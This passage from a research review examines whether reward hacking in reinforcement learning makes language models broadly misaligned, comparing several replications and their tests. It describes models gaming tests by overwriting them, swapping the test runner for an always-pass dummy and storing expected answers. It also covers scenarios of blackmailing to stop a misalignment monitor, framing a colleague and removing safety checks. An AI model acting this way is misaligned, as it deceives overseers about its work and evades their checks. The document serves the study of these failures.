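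All four models learned to hack in most runs when given the prompt. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration mistake produced a third version, in which models that had read the documents also got the prompt. All four learned to hack in that version.

### How the misalignment score works

The UK team dropped two of Anthropic's six misalignment tests. One required the model to decode a simple cipher before it could misbehave. Most open models couldn't decode it, so they scored zero whether or not they were inclined to misbehave. The boat agent would likewise score zero on a test for lying, because it can't lie at all. The other dropped test asked about the model's goals, and the original grader counted evasive answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned.

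Four tests remained:

- the open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues;
- questions about the model's own alignment, which can touch on subjects such as self-preservation;
- a "monitor disruption" scenario, in which a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment inside the model, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this;
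- a "frame colleague" scenario, in which the model is a trading assistant at a financial firm.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) adapts both scenarios for its own experiments and describes them in more detail. In the trading scenario, the assistant learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager turns out to have broken securities rules. The expansion would increase the assistant's returns and influence, and the assistant can bring it about by inventing a violation and blaming a colleague.

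Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers in the UK reproduction. Its instructions were to flag only clear cases, such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm, and to count gibberish and confusion as aligned. This makes false alarms less likely than with the original graders, which had flagged garbled text as strategic reasoning, but it also means the rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

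The overall score is an average of the test results, but the published scores match the results only if the total is divided by six. For example, one model's rates of 2.5, 5.5, 4 and 65 per cent add up to 77, and its published score is 12.8. Dividing by four, the number of tests still in use, would give 19.3. The published scores are therefore a third lower than the four-test average, though this doesn't affect comparisons between runs.

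A raw score is also not enough to show that hacking made a model behave worse, because training without hacking can do so too, as it did with GPT-3.5. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained "no-hack" baselines, giving copies of the models the same reinforcement learning with the exploits closed. Any difference between a hacking model and its baseline should then come from the hacking.

The control is imperfect because the hacking models probably went through many more effective weight updates than their baselines did. On problems this hard, a model that can't cheat will seldom pass the tests, and training skips problems on which all the answers get the same score.

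### Mostly one test

The table gives the results in per cent. For the prompted version, it includes only the four of twelve runs that the researchers singled out as most misaligned. Some of the twelve used a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's word choices move away from those it made before training.

| Source of the exploits | Model | Overall score | Open questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
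|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, no penalty | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, with penalty | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 18 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B, no penalty | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B, no penalty | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
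| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 2 | 44 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 14.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3 | 71 |
| Both | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 3 | 16 |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B, seed 2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14 | 0 |

The most affected model framed its colleague in 71 per cent of attempts, and this test accounted for four fifths of its overall score. On the open questions, where Betley and colleagues' models had praised dictators, no model in the table scored above 4.4 per cent. If learning to hack had given these models a generally bad character, their misbehaviour would probably be spread more evenly across the tests. GPT-OSS 20B had the opposite pattern to Olmo 7B, disrupting the monitor fairly often but almost never framing anyone.

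GPT-OSS 120B isn't in the table. Its score hardly rose in the prompted version. When it had both the documents and the prompt, it learned to hack and its score fell significantly.

The trading scenario also resembles the coding problems. The board has set a condition, one more violation, and the assistant can meet it with a fake, much as a model can alter a test report so that a failure appears as a pass. Nobody had rewarded the models for framing people, so this counts as misbehaviour outside the training task. But a model that had learned only to look for conditions it could fake might frame the colleague without aiming to harm anyone, and that habit would not lead it to praise dictators. One could test this with a version in which the assistant gains nothing by framing the colleague.

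The low rates on the open questions are weaker evidence than they look, because these questions may not detect much misalignment in models like Olmo. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the original and best-known method for causing emergent misalignment. Its overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points, and its answers to the open questions hardly changed. Hacking in reinforcement learning led to scores of about the same size in this model as this fine-tuning did.

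### Seeds and baselines

The results also vary widely between runs. With the documents, one Olmo 7B run framed its colleague 65 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent. With both documents and prompt, the rates were 44 and 71 per cent. If each rate comes from about 100 attempts, as the whole numbers suggest, chance in sampling the answers would rarely produce gaps that large, so the runs themselves must have turned out differently. Error bars around a single run's score don't capture this difference, and two seeds per model are too few to show how much runs vary.

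Compared with the no-hack baselines, the rise in overall score with documents was significant for Olmo 32B. It was less clear for the more misaligned Olmo 7B, because its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. The rise on the trading scenario alone was significant for both models.

It is unclear whether one of the prompted runs, Olmo 7B without the KL penalty, learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues told a reader that Olmo 7B did not learn to hack without the penalty, but an appendix to their post describes such a run as hacking at a rate similar to its counterpart with the penalty. If the reply applies to the run in the table, a model that hadn't learned to hack framed its colleague 18 per cent of the time, as often as one that had. The prompted result for Olmo 7B would then have little to do with hacking.

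For most runs, the researchers also hand-picked which version of the model to test, choosing one from just after hacking peaked. They hand-picked the most alarming transcripts too, and say so. These transcripts show that a model trained to hack can sometimes behave very badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Jose and Stastny's replication is narrower but has more runs per condition. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct program would fail, and told it about two exploits. Misalignment rose when models began to hack during training, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This is good evidence that the hacking matters, and not just the training. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten results. Two came from the monitor and trading scenarios, and eight were ratings from an automated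 auditor, a language model that puts the tested model through invented situations.

The effect was modest in models that were given the exploits only in the prompt. Excluding the monitor scenario, which gave strange results in these experiments, learning to hack raised Llama's score from 0.265 to 0.298.

### Misalignment before any hacking

Golechha and colleagues also tested their models after they had read the documents but before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B already scored significantly higher than the same models without the documents, while the two smaller models showed no significant change. Hacking can't have caused this rise, because none of the models had yet been rewarded for it. Anthropic had reported no such effect.

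Dilution could explain the difference, but it didn't help when Jose and Stastny tried it. According to them, Anthropic avoided an initial rise only by using one particular set of documents and mixing it with 99 times as much ordinary text. The UK team used their documents undiluted. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, in equal parts with ordinary text. Its rate on the monitor scenario rose from about 0 to about 90 per cent, while the other tests changed little. When they cut the documents to 10 or 1 per cent of the mixture, the overall score rose slightly further.

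The UK reproduction reports that the cause of the large effect in the monitor scenario is unknown, and mentions that the type of scenario it is based on has been criticised as unrealistic. Such a large increase on one test, with almost none on nine others, looks more like a peculiarity of the scenario than a change in the model's character.

The documents may also do damage unrelated to their content. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that this kind of fine-tuning can undo safety training and have other unintended effects. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, used documents to teach the model Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that they had already done so and did badly because it thought it was no longer capable enough.

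The loss of earlier safety training could explain the rise in GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI had trained to behave safely before it was trained on the documents. It explains the rise in Olmo 32B less well, because that model was trained on the documents before its developers had given it any safety training.

The documents may also change what a model learns from later hacking. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, again leaving out the monitor scenario, hacking raised the score of Llama models that had read the documents from 0.298 to 0.432. This increase of 0.134 is about four times the 0.033 increase in models that hadn't read them. With the exploits closed, training raised the first group's score only to 0.334, so most of the increase depended on hacking.

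The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the full scale, the four hacking runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that the document group would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126 (about 0.008).

In the UK experiments, Olmo 7B fits this pattern. It scored about 4 with the prompt alone and between 10 and 15 with the documents. Olmo 32B doesn't fit, since it scored about 6 in every version, although it was the one whose score the documents had raised before any hacking. The comparison for Olmo 7B also isn't clean, because the researchers used different starting models. For the prompted version, they used a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. For the version with documents,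 they used an earlier model and gave it only their own shorter training, which may have left it easier to push into misbehaviour.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* suggests why the documents could matter. The three exploits have little in common as code, but articles that describe them all as reward hacking might lead the model to treat them as one trait, and possibly to connect that trait with a malicious character. The post also gives the main objection, that both Anthropic and the UK team saw some misalignment with prompts and no documents. But the prompt might have the same effect, because it also presents the exploits together as examples of one thing. GenProg and the other older systems had no such label for their tricks.

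### Hacking openly and hacking by reflex

The KL penalty affected the models' written reasoning as well as their speed of learning. Models trained with the penalty often hacked while describing an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning. Without the penalty, Olmo 32B more often reasoned openly about the hack and also showed more misalignment.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence, so UK AISI repeated the experiment in June 2026 with three seeds of Olmo 32B and, for Qwen 2.5 32B, one run with the penalty and one without. The penalty again made the reasoning less faithful to what the models did. Misalignment was about three times as high in the models that reasoned openly about hacking.

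The institute's explanation is that a model that reasons through a hack learns the misbehaviour more deeply, while a model that hacks without mentioning it may only have memorised a trick. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so they were easy to memorise. One reader of the March post deleted all the reasoning from a released model's answers and had it continue from there. The model still hacked in all 20 attempts, though without its reasoning it failed badly at the actual problem.

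Another possible explanation is that the penalty limits every kind of change, including misalignment, because it holds the model close to its original behaviour. To make the reasoning honest again, the institute trained a version that kept the penalty but also lost some reward whenever its reasoning didn't match its actions. This version reasoned openly about hacking and was significantly more misaligned, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. However, its reasoning had also moved further from the original model's, so the total amount of change may still matter.

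Measurement is also difficult because a grader that reads a model's reasoning has less to flag if the model doesn't write down its motives, as Golechha and colleagues acknowledge. This should matter less in the trading scenario, where the model has to make a false accusation to frame a colleague, and the grader can see it.

If the institute is right, hacking spread least in the language models that hacked most like the older agents. The network that found the Q*bert bug could not reason about what it was doing, so it could only repeat moves that had scored well. A language model can apparently learn a hack the same way, or it can learn it while identifying it as cheating, and only the second seems to carry much risk of wider misbehaviour. The evidence so far comes from a handful of runs and three very simple exploits.

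### Why the results were so uneven

Golechha and colleagues offer several guesses about why they didn't see high misalignment more consistently, including that their models were too small. Their results don't settle whether size was the reason. With the prompt, Olmo 32B scored higher than Olmo 7B, but with the documents the smaller model scored about twice as high. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, was among the least affected.

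They also suspect that open models associate reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does. They think emergent misalignment happens when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". A model that sees nothing wrong with passing a test by a trick has no reason to take that step, and neither does a model with little sense of identity. The researchers note that many open models struggle even to give their own name. They propose, but did not test, adding writing about AI safety to a model's training, or training it to have a more definite character, before it learns to hack. If they are right, either change would make the misalignment worse.

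They also suggest that, while a model can memorise three exploits separately, with a large and varied set it might be simpler to learn a general habit of seeking reward. They think such a habit would be more likely to affect the rest of the model's behaviour. This sounds plausible, but the best test so far is evidence against it. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, trained on a much wider range of exploits without documents, became frequent hackers but showed almost no other misalignment.

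## Models that hack without wider misbehaviour

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov studied what else Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learn when their training rewards hacking. They used reinforcement learning alone, without giving the models any articles or hints about the exploits, and both models found their first hacks fairly easily.

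Almost all the tasks involved programming. Some asked the model to fix bugs in existing software, some to rewrite part of a library without using the original, and some came from a programming olympiad. Yudelson and Ivanov also built synthetic tasks that checked answers in different ways, so that no single exploit would work on all of them. In earlier studies, one to three exploits generally worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them. Both models still found an exploit that worked on all the synthetic tasks, which was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It never became the main exploit, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training.

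The models also overwrote tests, looked up the expected answers, and changed settings so the tests didn't run. When the task was to write a compression algorithm, one trick was to save the uncompressed data in a file, return a short string in place of the compressed version, and read the data back from the file during decompression.

GPT-OSS 120B usually thought about the problem first, then wrote something like "let's cheat" and reasoned at length about how to do it. Kimi K2.5 most often stored the expected answers in its program, and Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it write that it was going to cheat.

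### A toolkit or a disposition

Yudelson and Ivanov then tested the models on tasks that were not in their training. These included coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, and games against a strong chess program in which the model could cheat. Both models attempted hacks much more often than before training, and succeeded more often.

Some of these hacks were new. In one task, the model had to speed up a calculation that ran on several processors. The researchers had in mind a loophole where the model would obtain more processors than it was allowed, but it mostly did the long calculations in advance and reused the results during the timed run.

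In other environments, the models were surprisingly bad at hacking. One was so similar to their training that the researchers had expected the models to hack it every time. In a maze task, the models could have searched the computer's files, found the one that calculated the reward, and noticed that it was easy to game. The few times a model found the file, it gamed the reward successfully, but usually the models didn't look very hard. In the transcripts, models often tried only the first exploit they thought of, or misjudged what would earn reward.

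Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that training gave the models a set of specific tricks and a mild inclination to use them. Hacking rose most on tasks that resembled the training or made the scoring obvious. If the models had learned a general drive to get reward, they argue, hacking should have risen fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to game.

On this reading, the models are like the imagined version of GenProg that remembers which changes worked, and they have no reason to misbehave when it gains them nothing.

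But the uneven results don't establish that the models lacked a general inclination to hack. A model could be inclined to exploit any reward but bad at finding flaws, and so succeed mainly on familiar or obvious ones. The maze result fits this explanation at least as well, since the models used the exploit when they came across it. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that limited ability may partly explain the results. EleutherAI's comparison of hacking when models are asked to and when they aren't would be one way to separate inclination from ability.

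### Near-zero scores

The models' behaviour outside hacking hardly changed. Yudelson and Ivanov ran the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's report on both models before and after training. The scores were about zero both times, except in the monitor disruption scenario, where Kimi sometimes misbehaved both before and after training.

The models also gave essentially no misaligned answers to the open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiment, and none to questions about their goals. An automated auditor found no significant difference between GPT-OSS 120B before and after training. The researchers talked to the models at various stages of training, and nothing stood out as misaligned.

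Both models were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, and did so when Yudelson and Ivanov instead used supervised fine-tuning to repeat the insecure-code experiment. This makes the null result much more informative than one for the looping boat would be. It is also more informative than Olmo 32B's low scores on the open questions in the UK reproduction, because fine-tuning on insecure code barely changed that model's answers to those questions.

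The result also counts against UK AISI's idea that a model learns misbehaviour more deeply when it reasons openly about a hack. GPT-OSS 120B repeatedly wrote that it was cheating, and training rewarded the cheating that followed. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained it without a KL penalty, the setting in which Golechha and colleagues had seen more misalignment. Evidently a model can call its own behaviour cheating, continue it, and still behave well elsewhere.

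It is less certain how close the true rates are to zero. If a test flags nothing in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent, because a model that misbehaves that often would still produce no cases in 100 attempts about one time in twenty. Near-zero scores therefore rule out anything like the 71 per cent framing rate of the most affected Olmo model, but not rates as low as those most of the UK models had on the open questions. A zero on the cipher test, which the UK team dropped, may also mean little.

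A model that passes standard tests can still misbehave in particular circumstances. Domingues and colleagues point to research in which some methods of preventing emergent misalignment only hid it, leaving models that passed the usual tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained a trigger. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post asked whether they had looked for misalignment in coding-like settings or with the training prompts. The post reports no such test, which would be useful because a model trained almost entirely on code might misbehave only when a conversation looks like a programming task.

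### The same environments in a smaller model

A second team has since got a similar result with some of the same environments. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B for 50 steps, with eight attempts at each of 40 tasks per step, a total of 16,000 attempts. The model's hacking rate on coding problems with contradictory tests rose from 3 to 38 per cent, but severe emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5 per cent.

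Two other copies of the model were first taught a constitution, a written set of rules that forbids gaming an evaluation, and then went through the same training. Both still learned to hack, one on 52 per cent of the problems and the other on 13 per cent, but they stayed below the same 0.5 per cent ceiling.

In milder tests, the models were slightly more likely to take harmful actions in simulated workplaces after learning to hack, such as leaking confidential documents. Khursheed and colleagues also trained the two constitution models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the tests before grading so that tampering with them earned no reward. Harmful actions did not increase after this training, so the earlier increase probably came from rewarding the hacks.

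The evidence on lying is weaker. One constitution model's rate of lying on a set of factual questions rose from 18.6 to 29.4 per cent after it learned to hack, but an identical copy given the ordinary coding training rose to 25.2 per cent, so more than half of the increase may not have been due to hacking. The other model lied slightly less after the hacking training than after the ordinary training.

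### Deception without broad misalignment

OpenAI had found a similar mixture a year earlier. An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that hacked coding tests with versions that didn't. The first, from the o3-mini family, learned to hack during reinforcement learning and ended up doing so about 80 per cent of the time. Its counterpart trained on the same kind of problems with a stricter grader and almost never tried to hack. The second, GPT-4o, was fine-tuned on 6,000 answers that tampered with tests, skipped them or stored the expected results, while its counterpart learned from honest answers.

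All four models scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, which uses 44 questions and counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that hacking might have subtler effects, so they tried three other tests:

- questions that the model could answer only with tools it didn't have, to see whether it would confidently state an answer anyway;
- tasks in which the model could do better on its assigned objective by removing a safety check;
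- questions about events after the model's training data ended, to see whether it would make up facts.

The hacking version of GPT-4o did substantially worse than its counterpart on all three. The hacking version of o3-mini did worse on the first two but not on the invented facts. During reinforcement learning, it became steadily more likely to bluff about missing tools, while the version with the strict grader became less likely to do so.

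It is debatable whether this counts as misbehaviour that earns no reward (distance 4). The second test is closer to distance 3, because removing a safety check helped the model with the objective it had been given, much as tampering with a test helps it pass. Bluffing about a missing tool is harder to classify because the question states no score, but like hacking a coding test, it is a way of appearing to have done a job without doing it. None of this looks like the hostility of the insecure-code models. But if a company used a model with these habits to run its software, faking results and switching off safety checks could do more damage than praising dictators.

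Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their own models may have learned to seek apparent success, and the OpenAI results fit that description well. Those results show why a zero on a test of malicious answers isn't enough to tell whether hacking has spread. Even on the 44 questions, Wang and colleagues saw one sign of change. A persona feature linked to toxic characters was more active in the hacking GPT-4o than in the honest version, though less active than in models that had become broadly misaligned.

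They got a different result from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This model already gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, mainly a few kinds of dangerous or cruel advice. Fine-tuning on reward hacks raised that rate, but only in those areas. Fine-tuning on harmless data written by people had the same effect, so the change can't have depended on learning to cheat. Across the two kinds of data, the increases were up to threefold.

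A reader discussing Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment cited another null result from March 2026. OpenAI had tested o3 during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. It found no misaligned answers to the insecure-code questions or to questions about the model's goals, and no sign of a villainous character in the model's reasoning. But successful reward hacking was very rare throughout that training, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to a model that hacks all the time.

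### Why there was so little spread

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for why they saw less misalignment than earlier studies. One is that Kimi and GPT-OSS aren't prone to becoming misaligned this way. They doubt this is the main reason, because both models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning and the UK team saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS.

This explanation probably deserves more weight than they give it, because a model's starting character may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, than in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained models to give bad advice. Earlier safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the models became under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning the models without it became substantially more misaligned. Kimi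 and GPT-OSS could therefore be vulnerable to wider misalignment when fine-tuned on insecure code but resistant to it when they discover hacks themselves.

Golechha and colleagues got similar results for GPT-OSS 120B, the only model that both teams trained. Neither team found that learning to hack made the model clearly more misaligned.

Readers of the post offered versions of this explanation. One suggested that Claude's character is more consistent across contexts, so a change in one context is more likely to show up in others. Another suspected that models not trained to reason at length are more susceptible. Llama 3.3 70B, in which Jose and Stastny found misalignment, fits the second idea. But training a model to reason at length doesn't always protect it, since Wang and colleagues made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding it for bad advice.

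The variety of the exploits could also have mattered. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected that hacks a model can't memorise would spread further, because the model has to think about cheating each time. They now wonder whether the opposite is true. A model that repeats one trick everywhere might come to see itself as a reward hacker, while a model with many tricks could learn when to use each one without changing its character.

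This would explain why the UK team saw more misalignment with only three exploits, but it doesn't easily explain Anthropic's result. Yudelson and Ivanov think it unlikely that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, where hacking led to strong misalignment. They also admit that they came up with the idea after seeing the results. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on three exploits and the other on thirty, until both hacked equally often.

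Another possibility is that the models learned to hack only in software tasks, which made up nearly all of their training. They did hack far more often in those tasks than in others. But the insecure-code experiment and the UK reproduction used only code and still produced at least some misalignment. The models' hacking also increased on the 973 non-coding tasks in a test called School of Reward Hacks. One of these tasks is to write a thank-you note, which is scored by how often it uses words like "grateful".

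Weak training is a more ordinary explanation. Kimi was difficult to train, and in one set of bug-fixing tasks it never discovered how to hack. Towards the end of its run, GPT-OSS 120B began to produce random text in a small fraction of its attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the settings that caused it may also have affected earlier stages. They can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

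Too little training is a poor explanation for the lack of misalignment in GPT-OSS, though, because the model had learned to hack very reliably. Jose and Stastny saw misalignment rise in Llama after runs of only 24 steps. They also point out that a model stops learning from a problem once it hacks on every attempt. A long run with two exploits may therefore include only a short period when the model is learning to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov's models had many exploits to discover, so they probably did more of this learning than Llama.

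The last explanation is that the models were missing the documents. The documents might have led them to treat the various exploits as a single bad trait, whereas a model that discovers the exploits separately might never group them this way. This explanation fits o3-mini, which showed no broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues mention neither documents nor hints in its training.

Documents are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for wider misalignment. Prompts alone led to some misalignment in earlier studies. Khursheed and colleagues taught GPT-OSS 20B its constitution partly through invented documents, which presented gaming an evaluation as a violation of the model's own rules. The model then learned to game evaluations, but still showed almost no severe misalignment. This isn't a perfect test, because the documents did not describe the particular exploits, but they did give the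 model a label that covered them all.

This evidence suggests that the choice of model matters most, and that documents add to the effect in models that are already susceptible. Llama became somewhat misaligned without documents and much more so with them, while GPT-OSS resisted in most of the conditions tried. Nobody has yet changed one factor at a time. A good start would be to train Llama in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments without hints or documents. If it became misaligned there, neither the variety of the exploits nor the lack of documents could explain why the other models did not.

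### Experiments that nobody published

One commenter under the post says that a number of researchers had privately tried to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack through reinforcement learning, some of them before Anthropic published its result. According to the commenter, these attempts failed and therefore went unpublished, so everyone knows about the few successes and not about "the many that failed". Another commenter mentions having unpublished results with little misalignment.

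These forum comments include no numbers, names or methods, and nobody outside those projects can check them. The claim is still plausible, because a model that learns to cheat at coding but otherwise behaves normally is an uninteresting result to publish. OpenAI's null result on coding hacks appeared in an appendix to a paper about models that did become misaligned.

Selective publication could make broad misalignment look more common than it is. To take invented numbers, suppose 20 teams teach a model to hack and 5 of them find broad misalignment. If all 5 publish but only 3 of the other 15 do, a reader sees misalignment in 5 of 8 studies, or 63 per cent, when it occurred in only 25 per cent of all the studies.

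The unpublished attempts could also have failed because the models never learned to hack, as EleutherAI reported for some of the Qwen models it trained by reinforcement learning. Such a failure is not evidence about whether hacking spreads, so only attempts that produced models that hacked often should count against the effect.

Even if the comment is right, the published cases are still evidence that reward hacking can cause broad misalignment. Selective publication can't easily explain why misalignment in Llama rose as the hacking began and stayed low in runs where the model never learned to hack. But the comment would lower the estimate of how often this happens. Reward hacking would seem to cause broad misalignment only in certain models under certain conditions, and Yudelson and Ivanov's result would seem to be the usual outcome.

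The contrast with older agents would also be smaller than it seems if researchers who looked for spread in language models mostly reported the times they found it, because positive cases would then be overrepresented. The older record contains few cases of spread partly because few people looked for it, which also makes the difference seem larger than it is.

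## Where the link might come from: character features learned in pretraining

Llama 3.3 70B became somewhat misaligned as it learned to hack coding tests, while GPT-OSS 120B hacked often but otherwise behaved as before. To explain this difference, we first need to know how training on one task can change a model's behaviour on another. Nearly all the research on this concerns models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, and its findings apply to reward hacking only if learning to hack affects other behaviour in the same way.

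### Two accounts of why narrow training spreads

Nadaf sorts the explanations into two families. One is the inference account, in which the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of author. People who are reckless about one subject tend to be reckless about others, so representing the kind of author helps the model predict the text. Training on thousands of examples of harmful code shifts this representation towards a worse author. Because the model relies on the representation for every answer, its answers change on every subject.

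A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts by treating a malicious author as a thousand times less likely than a helpful one, and each piece of insecure code is three times as likely to come from the malicious author. After n examples, the odds of a malicious author are

3ⁿ / 1000.

That is about 2 to 1 after seven examples and 59 to 1 after ten. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the ratio of three matters in much the same way. If helpful authors would write the same thing just as often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio may be close to 1 for insecure code labelled as teaching material and for a trick that gets a program past a badly written test.

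On the accumulation account, broad misalignment is the sum of side effects from training on a narrow task, and no underlying character is needed to explain it. Training adjusts whichever weights improve performance on that task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour.

If the model infers an author, then blocking its representation of that author should stop misalignment from spreading. The same amount of bad data should also do more harm when it covers four subjects instead of one, because bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad author. If the spread is only a side effect, there is no particular reason to expect either result.

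### The side effects of one training step

Both accounts have to work through the same arithmetic. Let T measure how strongly a model favours the answers in its training data, and let M measure how strongly it favours a misaligned answer to some unrelated question. The gradient ∇T lists how fast T rises as each weight increases, and ∇M does the same for M. A training step of size η moves the weights by η∇T, which changes M by approximately

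ΔM ≈ η (∇T · ∇M).

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two entries for each weight, then add up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Weight a represents the recklessness of the author the model is imitating, and b affects only code. Let T = a + b and M = a. Then ∇T = (1, 1) and ∇M = (1, 0), and their inner product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. A step of size 0.1 along ∇T raises both weights by 0.1, so T rises by 0.2 and M by 0.1, even though no training example involved the unrelated question. If T depended only on b, the inner product would be 0 and M would not change.

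Suppose instead that neither weight represents anything in particular, with T = a + b as before and M = 0.5a − 0.3b. The inner product is 0.2, so the same step still raises M, by 0.02. Another unrelated behaviour, equal to 0.3a − 0.5b, would fall by the same amount. This example illustrates the accumulation account, which can explain spread but gives no obvious reason why the side effects should so often be harmful. A positive inner product is compatible with either account.

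Nadaf measured the first training step in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, defining M as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. To compare datasets, Nadaf divided the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Insecure code scored 0.0192 and a random direction 0.0000029, so the link was already far above chance at the first step.

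However, ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233, and a version of the insecure code that no longer matched its prompts scored 0.0316. The first step of almost any training on real text seems to push this model towards misaligned answers. A similar effect may explain why fine-tuning on honest answers made GPT-3.5 hack more. Nadaf accepts that the accumulation account explains most of this shift. The case for inference depends on a much smaller effect of the code's apparent intent, and on experiments on the model's internals.

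The formula also describes only one small training step. In three finished models that had become broadly misaligned, the total change in the weights pointed towards M a fifth to a seventh as strongly as the first step on insecure code did. Nobody has measured what happens between that first step and the end of training.

### A toxic character in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for a representation of the character writing its text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and got 2.1 million features.

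They then compared each feature's activity as the model answered the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took 1,000 features whose activity had risen and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it answers. They picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In chats, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking the model to play a role. Adding the feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity alone separated the misaligned models from the aligned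 ones in their main experiments.

Their explanation is that a model may learn many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens any character that would give such answers, and the character's other habits come with it. In the two-weight example, the character is a. Training might favour a over b because all 6,000 training answers strengthen a character that makes them more likely, while only a few strengthen a weight that matters only for one kind of mistake.

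OpenAI took a version of o3-mini that had no safety training and rewarded it for writing insecure code. The model's reasoning then referred to such a character, a "bad boy" persona.

The other features suggest that a single villainous character isn't the whole explanation. Six of the ten relate to sarcasm, and one of these is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. This makes sense, because someone who writes that you should never see a doctor could be malicious but is quite likely joking. The features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors.

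Misalignment of this kind was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it from a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5 per cent. If a shared character were responsible, we would expect training on health advice to reduce misalignment in other areas too, though a shallow change of any kind might be easy to undo.

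### Blocking the author during training

A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning could be a symptom of misalignment instead of its cause, so Nadaf extracted a representation of the writer before using any misaligned model. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing its writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing its writer as carefully cautious. Any difference in the model's activity over the answer's words therefore came from the description.

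Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four directions that best captured the difference in each subject. The four sets overlapped heavily, scoring 0.51 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model apparently represents recklessness in similar ways across these subjects. About 82 per cent of the shared part lay outside the directions for writing style, so the overlap was mostly not due to tone.

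The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice with the author directions missing. If h is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at some point, and the columns of U are the author directions (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), the operation is

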